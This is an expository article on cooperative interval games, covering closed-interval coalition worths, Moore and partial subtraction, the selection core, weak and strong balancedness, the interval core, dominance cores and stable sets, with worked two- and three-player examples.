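# Cooperative interval games: coalition worths as closed intervals, selections, and the core under uncertain payoffs

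## Cooperative games, intervals and the model that joins them

A cooperative interval game is a mathematical model of a joint undertaking whose proceeds are uncertain. Each group of participants could earn some sum by working together, but everyone knows only the lowest and highest values that sum can take. The model belongs to cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory that studies which groups will form and how their members will divide the gains, rather than the moves of individual players. It dates from 2003, when three game theorists used it for bankruptcies with uncertain claims. Researchers have since applied it to airport charges, waiting lines, production planning and the design of networks.

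Much of the theory is about which divisions of the proceeds give no group a reason to leave. When the sums are exact, the standard answer is the core, and the interval theory starts from it.

### Exact worths and the core

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of players and a function v that assigns a real number v(S) to every subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. Each subset is a coalition, N is the grand coalition, and v(S) is the worth of S, which is what its members can earn together without anyone else's help. (If v(S) is a cost instead, the inequalities below are reversed.) One number per coalition is enough because the members can split v(S) among themselves in any proportions, as people can with money. These games are therefore called games with transferable utility, or TU games.

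Suppose now that everybody joins in, so that the players have v(N) to divide. A payoff vector x gives each player i an amount x_i. Write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive. The core is the set of payoff vectors with

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The equation means that the players divide exactly what they earn together. The inequalities ensure that no group can gain by leaving. If x(S) were less than v(S), the members of S could leave, earn v(S) by themselves and give each member more than x does. The definition, which goes back to Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley in the 1950s, requires stability but not fairness. A core payoff may give one player nearly all the gains, as long as no group of the others could earn more on its own.

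Some games have an empty core. Suppose three players earn nothing alone, 8 in any pair and 10 all together. A stable division would have to give every pair at least 8. Adding up the three conditions counts each player twice, so 2·x(N) ≥ 24 and the players would need 12, but they have only 10. If they try (4, 4, 2), players 1 and 3 hold 6 between them, and they can leave, earn 8 and split it 5 to 3. Player 2, who now has nothing, can offer player 3 an even split of 8, which raises player 3's payoff from 3 to 4. Player 1 then has nothing and can outbid player 2 in turn, so the bargaining never settles.

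The adding-up trick works in general. Call a collection of coalitions balanced if one can give each of them a positive weight λ_S such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. It helps to picture a timetable. Each player has one day to spend, and coalition S works for a fraction λ_S of the day with all its members present. In the three-player game each pair can work for half a day, which uses up everybody's time exactly and earns ½·8 + ½·8 + ½·8 = 12. A game is balanced if no such timetable earns more than the grand coalition does:

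Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced collection and its weights.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently proved that the core is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced, a result now called the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. A game with a non-empty core is balanced because, if x is in the core, any balanced weights λ_S satisfy Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ Σ λ_S x(S) = x(N) = v(N). The first equality holds because each player's payoff enters the sum with total weight 1. The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, by which the smallest total payoff that gives every coalition at least its worth equals the largest value of Σ λ_S v(S) over all balanced weights.

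In their survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) recall that applying the theorem requires checking only the minimal balanced collections, rather than infinitely many weights. A balanced collection is minimal if it contains no smaller balanced collection. For three players, this leaves five inequalities. The worth v(N) must be at least the sum of the three solo worths, at least each solo worth plus the worth of the opposite pair, and at least half the sum of the three pair worths. The game above satisfies four of these but fails the one on pairs. If v(N) rises from 10 to 12, the game just satisfies all five, and its core is the single vector (4, 4, 4). With two players, the only condition is v(1) + v(2) ≤ v(12).

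### Calculating with intervals

A closed interval [a, b] is the set of real numbers from a to b, including both endpoints. If a = b, the interval is called degenerate and is treated as the number a. Intervals are added endpoint by endpoint, [a, b] + [c, d] = [a+c, b+d], so [6, 8] + [2, 5] = [8, 13].

Subtraction is less innocent, and the literature has two versions of it. The one standard in interval analysis comes from Ramon Moore:

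[a, b] ⊖ [c, d] = [a−d, b−c].

Moore's subtraction gives [6, 8] ⊖ [2, 5] = [1, 6]. Van den Brink, Palanci and Alparslan Gök (2017), in *Interval Solutions for TU-games*, explain this with a profit of between 6 and 8 from which one must pay a cost of between 2 and 5, so what remains is between 6 − 5 = 1 and 8 − 2 = 6. Moore's subtraction is defined for any two intervals, and in the opposite order it gives [2, 5] ⊖ [6, 8] = [−6, −1].

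Partial subtraction takes low from low and high from high:

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a−c, b−d], provided that [a, b] is at least as wide as [c, d].

Without the proviso, the lower end can exceed the upper end. For [6, 8] − [2, 5] the rule would give [4, 3], which is not an interval, so this difference does not exist. The reverse difference, [2, 5] − [6, 8], does exist and equals [−4, −3].

Partial subtraction fails on half of all pairs of intervals, but it is useful because it undoes addition. Subtracting [6, 8] from [2, 5] this way gives [−4, −3], and adding [6, 8] back returns [2, 5]. Moore's subtraction gives [−6, −1], and adding [6, 8] to that gives [0, 7]. Similarly, partial subtraction of [2, 5] from itself gives [0, 0], while Moore's gives [2, 5] ⊖ [2, 5] = [−3, 3]. Moore's answer is right if the two amounts merely have the same bounds and can vary separately, but absurd if they are the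 same amount. The choice between the operations therefore involves a view about whether two uncertain quantities move together. This matters when calculating what a player adds to a coalition, which is the coalition's worth with that player minus its worth without. It also affects the Shapley value, a well-known division rule that averages these contributions over all the orders in which players might arrive.

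By convention, interval I is weakly better than interval J if both its ends are at least as high as those of J. Thus [3, 5] is weakly better than [2, 4], and [1, 1] is weakly better than [0, 1] although it is narrower. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way, including any in which one interval lies strictly inside the other. *Cooperative Interval Games* (Alparslan Gök, 2009), the doctoral thesis that developed much of the theory, gives the example of [0, 1] and [−1, 2]. A cautious player would want [0, 1] for its higher minimum, and a bold one would want [−1, 2] for its higher maximum.

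A weakly better interval can still yield a smaller payoff. For example, [3, 5] may yield 3 while [2, 4] yields 4. To guarantee at least as much, an interval's low end must be no lower than the other's high end, and Alparslan Gök has a separate relation for that case. A coalition that stays in an agreement because its promised interval is weakly better than its own may therefore regret staying.

### The interval game

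An interval game keeps the set of players and replaces each number v(S) with a closed interval w(S) = [L(S), U(S)]. The empty coalition gets [0, 0]. Alparslan Gök illustrates the definition with gloves. Players 1 and 2 each own a left-hand glove, and player 3 owns a right-hand one. A single glove is worth nothing, and a pair will sell for between 10 and 20 euros. Then w(13) = w(23) = w(123) = [10, 20], and every other coalition has [0, 0].

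Every interval game defines three ordinary games. The lower game L gives each coalition the lower end of its interval, the upper game U gives it the upper end, and the length game gives it the width U(S) − L(S). In the glove game, these games assign 10, 20 and 10 to each coalition that can make up a pair. Ordinary games are the special case in which all widths are zero.

A selection of w is an ordinary game v with v(S) in w(S) for every coalition S. The lower and upper games are selections, and so is every mixture of high and low worths, because the number for each coalition is chosen separately. In the glove game, for example, one selection gives players 1 and 3 a worth of 20 but gives players 2 and 3, and all three together, a worth of 10, even though each figure is the price of one pair of gloves. This selection has an empty core, because players 1 and 3 could earn twice what the whole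 group earns.

In an interval game the players know only a lower and an upper bound on each coalition's worth, so they cannot compute an expected worth or call the middle of an interval likelier than its ends. Games with random payoffs, which Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot began to study in the 1970s, give each coalition a random variable with a known distribution. The players can then promise one another sums that add up to the median, say, or divide the expected value and agree on shares of the risk. Grabisch and Lorenzini trace the difference to two sources of ignorance. A worth may depend on a state of the world that is not yet determined, which suits random variables, or people may know the worth imprecisely, which suits intervals.

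Real cases can fit either model, and in practice the choice depends on what information the players have. For example, a retailer's demand next month depends on the state of the world, but retailers may know only its minimum and maximum.

Özcan and Weber (2026), in *Advances in cooperative game theory under uncertainty*, count interval games among the earliest and most influential approaches to uncertain cooperation. They also state the main complaint against these games, that an interval implicitly treats all the values between its bounds as equally relevant. They prefer fuzzy intervals, which give each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The complaint is fair if it means that an interval does not rank the values it contains. However, an interval should not be read as a uniform distribution, because a uniform distribution assigns probabilities and an interval does not.

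Interval bounds can arise even when every worth is known exactly. Van den Brink and colleagues start from such a game and take v(S) as the lower bound for S. The upper bound is what remains of v(N) after the players outside S take their own worth. In the three-player game above, player 1 gets [0, 2], since the other two can secure 8 of the 10, while each pair gets [8, 10] and the grand coalition [10, 10]. The lower bound is a pessimistic view of what a coalition can claim, and the upper bound is an optimistic one. The grand coalition's interval has width zero here, so partial subtraction is undefined when a wider interval is subtracted from it, and van den Brink and colleagues use Moore's subtraction instead.

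Most of the literature takes w as given, but Parilina, Savaşkan and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristic functions for cooperative interval games*, derive it from a game of strategy in which each player's payoff is an interval. They calculate a coalition's worth in two ways, as the most it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do, and as the most that the outsiders cannot stop it from getting. The two are equal when payoffs are exact and strategies can be randomised, but they can differ when payoffs are intervals. In the numerical examples, the division of the gains changes with the method.

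### From bankruptcy to a general theory

The founding paper is by Dimitrov, Tijs and Branzei (2003), in *Shapley-like values for interval bankruptcy games*. A firm has failed, its estate is a known sum E, and the creditors' claims together exceed it. Each claim is uncertain but lies within known bounds. The worth of a group of creditors is whatever remains after everyone outside the group has received a full claim, or zero if nothing remains:

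w(S) = [max(0, E − highest claims outside S), max(0, E − lowest claims outside S)].

Suppose two creditors have claims in [60, 70] and [80, 90] on an estate of 100. Creditor 1 can count on between 100 − 90 = 10 and 100 − 80 = 20, creditor 2 on between 30 and 40, and the two together on exactly 100. The paper defined two division rules for such games, modeled on the Shapley value, and studied how they relate.

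Branzei, Dall'Aglio and Tijs (2013), in *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules*, returned to the construction and proved that any exact claims within the bounds produce an ordinary bankruptcy game that is a selection of the interval game, and that no narrower intervals would contain all these games. They also found that when the estate is uncertain too, two problems can have the same interval game but different awards. An estate in [6, 8] gives the same interval game with claims in [6, 7] and [2, 3] as with claims in [6, 7.5] and [2, 3]. Yet a division rule modelled on rulings in the Babylonian Talmud awards the first creditor [4.5, 6.5] in the first case and [4.5, 6.75] in the second. With exact data the rule depends only on the bankruptcy game, but with interval data it needs information that the interval game doesn't contain.

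The general theory developed in Tilburg, where Tijs worked, and at the Middle East Technical University in Ankara, where Sırma Zeynep Alparslan Gök wrote her thesis with Tijs as co-supervisor. *Cooperation under interval uncertainty* (Alparslan-Gok, Miquel and Tijs, 2009) extended the core and related notions to two-player interval games by analysing their selections, which are ordinary games, one at a time. In parallel, Alparslan Gök, Branzei and Tijs worked out a different approach, in which the players agree on intervals as payoffs and convert them into sums of money once the true worth is known.

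In *Selection-based Approach to Cooperative Interval Games*, Bok and Hladík (2014), working in Prague, objected that earlier work dealt almost exclusively with interval payoffs, which leave the players with further uncertainty. They wrote that nobody had studied selections systematically. This was largely true for games with more than two players, but the Tilburg group's paper on two-player games is almost entirely about selections. Bok and Hladík went on to characterise the interval games whose selections all share some familiar property. Bok (2018) continued this work in *On convexity and solution concepts in cooperative interval games*.

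Definitions vary between the original papers, so it helps to check them in each one. The minus sign is the most confusing case. Bok uses it for partial subtraction and warns that interval analysts use it for Moore's subtraction, as he and Hladík had done four years earlier. Branzei and colleagues also use it for Moore's subtraction.

The word "core" is nearly as ambiguous. Older papers use it without qualification for the set of payoff vectors that are in the core of at least one selection. Bok and Hladík found this confusing and renamed the set the selection core, to distinguish it from the interval core, whose members are vectors of intervals. In Alparslan Gök's thesis, the symbols for the two sets differ only in the shape of the letter C.

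### Two partners

A small game of Alparslan Gök's illustrates the difficulties. Two people can each run a business alone or run one together. Partner 1 would earn between 1 and 3 alone, partner 2 would earn between 2 and 5 alone, and the joint business would earn between 10 and 12.

| Coalition | Interval w | Lower game L | Upper game U | Length game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | [1, 3] | 1 | 3 | 2 |
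| Partner 2 | [2, 5] | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | [10, 12] | 10 | 12 | 2 |

The joint business is worth forming because it earns 10 even in its worst year, while the partners could make at most 3 + 5 = 8 separately. Every selection therefore has a non-empty core, so the game is what Alparslan Gök calls strongly balanced. The joint interval is narrower than partner 2's, so uncertainty does not always grow with the size of the group, and the partial difference w(12) − w(2) does not exist. The partial difference w(12) − w(1) is [9, 9]. Moore's subtraction gives [5, 10] for w(12) − w(2) and [7, 11] for w(12) − w(1).

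A selection of this game is a choice of three numbers: s₁ between 1 and 3, s₂ between 2 and 5, and t between 10 and 12. Its core consists of the payoffs that add up to t and give partner 1 at least s₁ and partner 2 at least s₂. In the plane, these payoffs form a line segment from (s₁, t − s₁) to (t − s₂, s₂). The segment runs from (1, 9) to (8, 2) in the lower game and from (3, 9) to (7, 5) in the upper game. The two segments do not intersect, because the payoffs add up to 10 on the first and 12 on the second.

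Suppose the partners agree on 2 for partner 1 and 8 for partner 2. If the worths are those of the lower game, neither has a reason to leave. If partner 1 could earn 3 alone, partner 1 does better by leaving. The division (4, 6) is safer because it gives each partner at least the most they could earn alone. But it divides only 10, so if the business brings in 12, the partners have not agreed how to divide the other 2. No pair of fixed numbers can add up to every total between 10 and 12.

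One may accept (2, 8) as stable because some selection supports it, or reject it because other selections do not. One may decline to judge fixed sums while the total is uncertain, and ask for interval payoffs that add up to [10, 12]. Or one may first replace each interval with a single number and use the ordinary core. All four approaches start from the same bounds for the partners, but they disagree about what makes a division stable when the players know the worths only within bounds.

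## Payoffs that are stable in at least one selection

Whatever the true worths in an interval game turn out to be, they form an ordinary game, called a selection. Ordinary games already have a theory of stability, so one can study an interval game through its selections. In this approach, a payoff assigns a number to each player and is stable if it lies in the core of at least one selection.

Alparslan-Gok and colleagues took this approach to two-player games in 2009. They described a division rule as a curve that assigns a division to every possible total and never lowers either player's payoff when the total rises. Bok and Hladík, who studied games with any number of players, preferred this approach over interval payoffs because a selection contains no uncertainty. In their 2015 talk *Recent Results on Cooperative Interval Games*, they called the union of the cores of all selections the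 most natural core for an interval game.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. A single selection contains no uncertainty, but the players do not know which selection is the true one, and a payoff that is stable in one may be unstable in another. Under the selection view, each player is assigned a definite payoff, but the division may not be stable or even add up to the money available.

### From a union to a list of inequalities

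An imputation of an ordinary game v is a payoff vector that shares out v(N) exactly and gives each single player i at least v(i). The core adds the same demand for larger coalitions. Both notions carry over to an interval game w in the same way. A selection imputation is an imputation of at least one selection of w, and the selection core is the union of the cores of all selections:

SC(w) = ⋃ C(v), taken over all selections v of w.

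Stability in at least one selection has a precedent in interval linear algebra, which studies linear equations and inequalities whose coefficients lie within known bounds. Bok's bachelor's thesis (2014), which shares its title with Alparslan Gök's doctoral thesis, defines the terms. A weak solution satisfies a system for at least one choice of numbers within the bounds, and a strong solution satisfies it for every choice. A system is strongly solvable if every choice gives a system that has a solution, even if the solutions differ. The core conditions form a linear system in which only the worths are uncertain. The selection core is therefore its set of weak solutions, and the much smaller strong core is its set of strong solutions. A game is strongly balanced when this system is strongly solvable.

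Taken literally, the definition would have one compute infinitely many cores and join them up. There is no need to. A payoff vector x belongs to the selection core exactly when

L(N) ≤ x(N) ≤ U(N), and x(S) ≥ L(S) for every coalition S other than N.

Suppose first that x lies in the core of some selection v. Then x(N) = v(N), which lies between L(N) and U(N), and every other coalition S gets x(S) ≥ v(S) ≥ L(S). So x satisfies every condition on the list.

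Now suppose that x satisfies the listed conditions. Let v(N) = x(N), and let v(S) = L(S) for every other coalition S. The first condition puts v(N) inside w(N), so v is a selection. The payoff x distributes exactly v(N) and gives every coalition at least its worth in v, so x is in the core of v.

A payoff vector x is a selection imputation if x_i ≥ L(i) for each player i and the total payoff lies between L(N) and U(N). The selection core also requires every other coalition S to receive at least L(S). With two players there are no other coalitions, so the two sets are the same.

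Each of these conditions is a linear inequality, and the selection core is bounded because no player gets less than L(i) and the total cannot exceed U(N). The selection core is therefore a convex polytope, even though it is a union of convex sets and such unions are not generally convex. Weak solutions do not form a convex set in general either. For example, the weak solutions of a·x = 1, with a anywhere in [−1, 1], are all x ≤ −1 and all x ≥ 1. The selection core has no such gap because the uncertain numbers appear only as bounds and never multiply a payoff.

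The polytope is a stack of slices, one for each total t between L(N) and U(N). The slice at t is the core of the selection that gives N the worth t and every other coalition its lowest worth. Other selections with the same total add no further payoff vectors, since raising a coalition's worth only tightens the constraint on x. *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* (2023) applies this reasoning to games in which only the worths of coalitions containing a certain player are known. For the kinds of completion it considers, the union of all the cores is the core of one game, in which each unknown worth is as low as it can be. The worth of the grand coalition is known, so the union is a single slice, which contains the core of the true game.

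### The partners' region

In the two-partner game the inequalities are

x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 2, and 10 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12.

The payoffs that are stable in at least one selection form a four-sided region in the plane with corners (1, 9), (8, 2), (10, 2) and (1, 11). For a total of t, the divisions in this region run from (1, t − 1) to (t − 2, 2), so partner 1's payoff has a range of t − 3. This range grows from 7 to 9 as the total goes from 10 to 12. Its average is 8, so the region has area 8 × 2 = 16.

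The core of the lower game is one edge of the region, and the core of the upper game covers only part of the opposite edge, from (3, 9) to (7, 5). The rest of that edge comes from mixed selections, in which the joint worth is at its maximum but at least one partner's solo worth is below its maximum. The point (1, 11), for instance, is in the core only when the joint worth is 12 and partner 1's solo worth is exactly 1.

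The numbers 3 and 5, the most the partners could earn alone, do not appear in the inequalities. If partner 2's interval were [2, 50] instead of [2, 5], the selection core would still be the same region of area 16. In every interval game, U(N) is the only upper end that affects the selection core.

### Some selection, every selection

An interval game is weakly balanced if at least one of its selections has a non-empty core, or equivalently, if its selection core is non-empty. It is strongly balanced if every selection has a non-empty core. Each property concerns infinitely many games, but Alparslan Gök reduces each to a test on a single game.

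For weak balancedness, the selection most favourable to stability gives the grand coalition U(N) and every other coalition S only L(S). *Some selection has a non-empty core if and only if this one does.* The "if" direction holds because the favourable game is itself a selection. Conversely, let x be in the core of any selection v. Adding the non-negative difference U(N) − v(N) to one player's payoff gives a payoff vector that sums to U(N). Every other coalition S still gets at least v(S) ≥ L(S), so this vector lies in the core of the favourable game.

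For strong balancedness, take the least favourable selection, in which the grand coalition earns only L(N) and every other coalition earns U(S). *Every selection has a non-empty core if and only if this one does.* One direction is immediate, because the unfavourable game is itself a selection. For the other, let x be in the core of the unfavourable game and let v be any selection. Adding v(N) − L(N) to one player's payoff in x makes the total v(N), and every other coalition still gets at least U(S) ≥ v(S). The new payoff is therefore in the core of v.

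For the two partners, the strong test requires 3 + 5 ≤ 10, which holds. If partner 2 could earn up to 50 alone, the selection core would stay the same, but the game would no longer be strongly balanced, because 3 + 50 exceeds 10. A game that passes the strong test also passes the weak one, because the favourable game is one of the selections. But a game can pass the weak test easily and still fail the strong one, which uses the opposite end of every interval.

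Both tests can also be written as comparisons of total payoffs. Let m be the smallest total that can give every coalition except N at least its lowest worth, and let M be the smallest total that can give each of them at least its highest worth. Each can be found by solving one linear program. The game is weakly balanced when m ≤ U(N) and strongly balanced when M ≤ L(N). Here m = 3 and M = 8.

By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the tests can also be stated with balanced weights. A game is strongly balanced when Σ λ_S U(S) ≤ L(N) for every balanced collection that does not contain the grand coalition. Alparslan Gök's definition omits this exclusion but needs it. The grand coalition with weight 1 is itself a balanced collection, so without the exclusion the condition would require U(N) ≤ L(N), which holds only if w(N) has width zero. The two-partner game would then fail, although Alparslan Gök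 presents it as strongly balanced. The proof that the condition is equivalent to every selection having a non-empty core also works only with N excluded. Bok avoids the problem by defining a game as strongly balanced when every selection has a non-empty core.

A three-player game shows how much the two properties can differ. The example comes from the slides of Bok and Hladík's talk, which do not compute its cores.

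| Coalition | Interval w | Most favourable selection | Least favourable selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 2] | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | [2, 7] | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | [3, 6] | 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | [4, 4] | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | [4, 9] | 4 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | [4, 9] | 4 | 9 |
| All three | [5, 7] | 7 | 5 |

The favourable selection has a nonempty core, but only just. Player 3 needs at least 3 and players 1 and 2 together need at least 4, which uses the whole 7. The other conditions can be met within that total. So player 3 gets exactly 3, players 1 and 2 divide 4, and the selection core is the segment from (1, 3, 3) to (2, 2, 3). Any selection with a total below 7 has an empty core. The selection imputations, which ignore the worths of pairs, fill a solid tetrahedron, and the selection core is one of its edges.

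The least favourable selection is far from having a nonempty core. Player 2 could demand 7 and the other two players together could demand 9, a total of 16, but the group has only 5. The selection of this game that Bok and Hladík give as an illustration also has an empty core, because the single players' worths are 1, 3 and 4, which sum to 8, and the three together have only 7.

The lower and upper games are easier to read off than the special selections, but they cannot replace them. In this example the interval game is weakly balanced even though both games have empty cores. In the lower game, 5 must cover demands of 3 and 4, and in the upper game, 7 must cover solo demands totaling 15. In the glove game, by contrast, the lower and upper games both have nonempty cores, but a mixed selection has an empty one.

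If an interval game fails the weak test, every selection has an empty core, and Alparslan Gök calls the game strongly unbalanced. If a game is weakly but not strongly balanced, the players cannot tell from the bounds alone whether any stable division exists.

### Stable in one possible world

The main objection to the selection core is that membership guarantees very little. If x is in it, then in at least one of the games the players consider possible, no coalition has a reason to leave, but membership guarantees nothing about the other games.

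One can describe exactly which selections support a given payoff, mainly by using a construction by Bok and Hladík. A payoff x lies in the core of a selection v when v(N) = x(N) and every other v(S) lies between L(S) and the smaller of x(S) and U(S). For the partners' division (2, 8), the joint business must earn 10 and partner 1's solo worth must be at most 2, while partner 2's solo worth can be anything in its interval. For (1, 9), the business must also earn 10, but partner 1's solo worth must be exactly 1, because partner 1 would leave if it were higher. In the three-player game, the division (1, 3, 3) requires the worths of player 1, player 3 and the pair {1, 3} to be at their lower bounds, and the worth of the whole group to be at its upper bound.

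The selection core contains both (2, 8) and (1, 9), and it would not distinguish between them even if the probabilities of the worths were known. In the abstract of their 2015 talk, Bok and Hladík describe all the numbers in an interval as equally likely, which is an addition to the model that none of their results depends on. Under this assumption, if the business earns 10, partner 1 accepts 2 with probability one half and accepts 1 with probability zero.

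If the players sign a binding agreement before anyone learns the worths, partner 1 may be willing to gamble on (1, 9), though it is hard to see why, as 1 is the least that partner could get by working alone. If the players can leave after learning the worths, the agreement fails in nearly every case. Grabisch and Lorenzini describe a model by Habis and Herings (2011) that covers the second case. The worths depend on a state of the world, the players cannot bind themselves before they learn it, and an agreement lists one division for each state. In an acceptable agreement, each division lies in the core of the game for its state, and no coalition can improve on the agreement with a similarly stable plan of its own.

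An interval game has no list of states, but its selections can serve as states. The first of Habis and Herings's conditions then requires a core payoff in every selection, which is possible exactly when the game is strongly balanced. So the partners can safely start their business without fixing a division, because a stable one will exist whatever the worths turn out to be. But they cannot pick just any point of the selection core in advance and expect it to remain stable. A few points come close, such as (4, 6), which is stable whenever the business earns 10. Alparslan-Gok and colleagues called the set of such divisions in two-player games the mini-core set.

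Bok and Hladík concede that the selection core is a weak concept, but defend it on the grounds that when it is empty, no selection has a stable payoff. Suppose the joint business would earn between 1 and 2 instead of between 10 and 12. The partners would need at least 1 + 2 = 3 to stay together, so they could stop negotiating at once.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. It justifies asking whether the set is empty, which the weak test settles with one game, but gives no reason for choosing a payoff from the set when it is not empty. A better defence, given in the slides, is that the selection core contains every stable payoff that could occur, while the interval core can omit some. One can therefore use the selection core to reject proposals. If partner 2 suggests (0.5, 10), partner 1 can refuse without knowing any of the true worths, because partner 1 is sure of at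 least 1 alone.

Grabisch and Lorenzini remark, about a different model, that the natural core after the uncertainty has cleared is the ordinary core of the game that turned out to be true. The selection core is the union of the ordinary cores of all the games that might turn out to be true. It therefore contains every division that could prove stable, but this alone is not a reason to recommend any of them.

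How much the forecast excludes depends on the lower ends of the intervals. If no coalition smaller than N is guaranteed more than its members are guaranteed separately, any division that meets the demands of single players also meets those of larger coalitions, so the selection core is the whole set of selection imputations. *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (2022) reports a similar result for games in which only the solo worths and the worth of the grand coalition are known. The divisions that are stable in some completion are then exactly the imputations, even if only a restricted class of completions is allowed. No division is stable in all of them.

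## Payoffs given as intervals

If the two partners must sign an agreement before they know what the business will earn, any fixed sums they write down will match the true total only by luck. Alparslan Gök, Branzei and Tijs (2009), in *Convex Interval Games*, consider people and firms that know only the bounds on the worths and cannot wait to learn the exact values. They can still agree in advance on a range for each player. For instance, each partner might sign for a payoff between 5 and 6.

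A range doesn't fix how much a player will receive, and Alparslan Gök and colleagues concede that an agreement on ranges alone is "a very weak contract". They say the players must also write down how they will turn the ranges into sums of money once they know the total. Before that, the players need to know which ranges they could all accept.

### The interval core

Give each player i an interval I_i = [a_i, b_i], and let I(S) stand for the sum of the intervals of the players in S. The vector of intervals is an interval imputation if

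I(N) = w(N), and I_i is weakly better than w(i) for every player i.

It belongs to the interval core if I(S) is also weakly better than w(S) for every coalition S. Alparslan-Gok, Branzei and Tijs (2008), in *Cores and Stable Sets for Interval-Valued Games*, studied the interval core, the interval dominance core and interval stable sets.

The equation makes the lowest payoffs add up to L(N) and the highest to U(N). So for any amount the grand coalition earns between these bounds, the players can choose payoffs from their ranges that add up to that amount. The widths of the ranges add up to U(N) − L(N), so the players also divide the uncertainty about the total.

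Both addition and the "weakly better" relation treat the low ends and the high ends separately. The conditions therefore split in two, and a vector of intervals [a_i, b_i] belongs to the interval core exactly when

a is in the core of L, b is in the core of U, and a_i ≤ b_i for every player i.

The last condition matters a great deal, although it only requires each [a_i, b_i] to be an interval.

For the two partners, a = (p, 10 − p) is in the core of the lower game when p is between 1 and 8, and b = (q, 12 − q) is in the core of the upper game when q is between 3 and 7. Both partners have proper intervals only if q is at least p and at most p + 2. The pairs (p, q) that meet these conditions form a parallelogram. The first four rows of the table are its corners, and the last row is a point inside it.

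| Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Who bears the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | [9, 9] | Partner 1 |
| [3, 3] | [7, 9] | Partner 2 |
| [5, 7] | [5, 5] | Partner 1 |
| [7, 7] | [3, 5] | Partner 2 |
| [5, 6] | [5, 6] | Both equally |

The agreement ([5, 6], [5, 6]) gives each partner 5 when the total is lowest and 6 when it is highest. Neither could ever earn more than 5 alone, so neither can regret signing.

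The agreement ([1, 3], [9, 9]) passes the same test. Partner 2 receives a fixed 9 and partner 1 receives the rest, which has the same bounds as partner 1's solo earnings. If the business earns 10 in a year when partner 1 could have made 3 alone, partner 1 gets 1. The agreement still counts as stable because "weakly better" compares only worst case with worst case and best case with best case. This comparison is reasonable if the partners' solo and joint earnings rise and fall together, but hard to defend otherwise.

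The requirement a_i ≤ b_i excludes some divisions here. The division (8, 2) is in the core of the lower game, but an agreement with these low ends would have to give partner 1 at least 8 when the business earns 12. Partner 2 would then get at most 4, less than the 5 that partner 2 needs in the upper game.

Alparslan Gök shows that the interval core is convex, so any weighted average of two stable agreements is also stable. If the same players run two separate ventures and have an interval-core agreement for each, the sum of the two agreements is in the interval core of the combined game.

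An interval core can be empty when the selection core is not. In an example from Alparslan Gök, two players have solo worths [2, 4] and [5, 6] and a joint worth of [6, 8]. The lowest solo worths add up to 7, which is more than the lowest joint worth, so the lower game has an empty core and so does the interval game. But if the joint worth turns out to be 8 and the solo worths are 2 and 5, the players can split the 8 as (2.5, 5.5), which gives both more than they would get alone. A non-empty interval core always implies a non-empty selection core, because the lower and upper games are themselves selections.

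### Domination and stable sets

The interval core compares each proposal with what the coalitions could earn alone. An older idea in game theory is to compare proposals with one another to find those that some coalition could credibly replace.

Let I and J be interval imputations. I dominates J via coalition S if every member of S receives a better interval in I than in J (weakly better and not identical), and w(S) is weakly better than I(S). The second requirement means that S could afford the improvement from its own worth. The interval dominance core consists of the interval imputations that no other interval imputation dominates. An interval stable set is a set A of interval imputations with two properties:

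- No member of A dominates another member.
- For every interval imputation outside A, some member of A dominates it.

The three notions are nested. *The interval core lies inside the dominance core, which lies inside every stable set.*

The interval core is contained in the dominance core. Suppose, to the contrary, that some J dominates an interval-core element I via S. Every member of S does better under J, so J(S) is better than I(S). Since w(S) is weakly better than J(S), it is also better than I(S). But I is in the interval core, so I(S) is weakly better than w(S), a contradiction. The dominance core is contained in every stable set A, because any interval imputation outside A is dominated by some member of A and so is not in the dominance core.

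Alparslan Gök uses a three-player game to show that the first inclusion can be strict. Players 1 and 2 together are worth [2, 2], all three players together are worth [1, 1], and every other coalition is worth [0, 0]. The interval core is empty because players 1 and 2 must together receive at least 2 and only 1 is available. Since w(N) has width zero, every payoff interval does too, and an interval imputation is three non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

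If player 3 receives something, players 1 and 2 can split it between them, because the worth of their coalition covers it. If player 3 receives nothing, players 1 and 2 already share the whole 1, and no other interval imputation gives both of them more. No other coalition can improve on such a division either. The dominance core therefore consists of all divisions (x, 1 − x, 0). It is also the only stable set, since every other imputation is dominated by at least one of these divisions.

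None of these divisions is a sensible agreement, because players 1 and 2 settle for 1 when they could earn 2 by excluding player 3. Domination does not rule them out because the rival proposal must also be an interval imputation, and so must add up to w(N).

In ordinary games, the core and the dominance core coincide if, for every coalition S, v(N) is at least v(S) plus the solo worths of the players outside S. Under this condition, a coalition that gets less than its worth can raise its members' payoffs and still leave enough to give every other player at least their solo worth.

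The two sets also coincide in some interval games. In the glove game, where players 1 and 2 own left-hand gloves and player 3 owns the only right-hand one, both sets contain the single vector ([0, 0], [0, 0], [10, 20]). If player 1 received anything, players 2 and 3 could make a pair without player 1 and share that amount between them. The same applies to player 2, so player 3 gets everything and bears all the uncertainty.

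Branzei, Branzei and Gok later introduced an interval nondominated core and showed that it equals the interval core. *Some results on cooperative interval games* identifies a class of interval games in which the interval core is the unique stable set, just as the core is the unique stable set in ordinary convex games.

### I-balancedness and the missing condition

Ordinary games have a complete test for a non-empty core, the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Its natural interval version replaces numbers with intervals. An interval game is I-balanced if

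w(N) is weakly better than Σ λ_S w(S) for every balanced collection and its weights.

This definition also applies to each endpoint separately, so a game is I-balanced exactly when its lower and upper games are both balanced.

In a 2008 paper, Alparslan Gök and colleagues announced the theorem that the interval core is non-empty if and only if the game is I-balanced. Alparslan Gök's thesis proves it in three steps, and *Convex Interval Games* quotes it as an established result.

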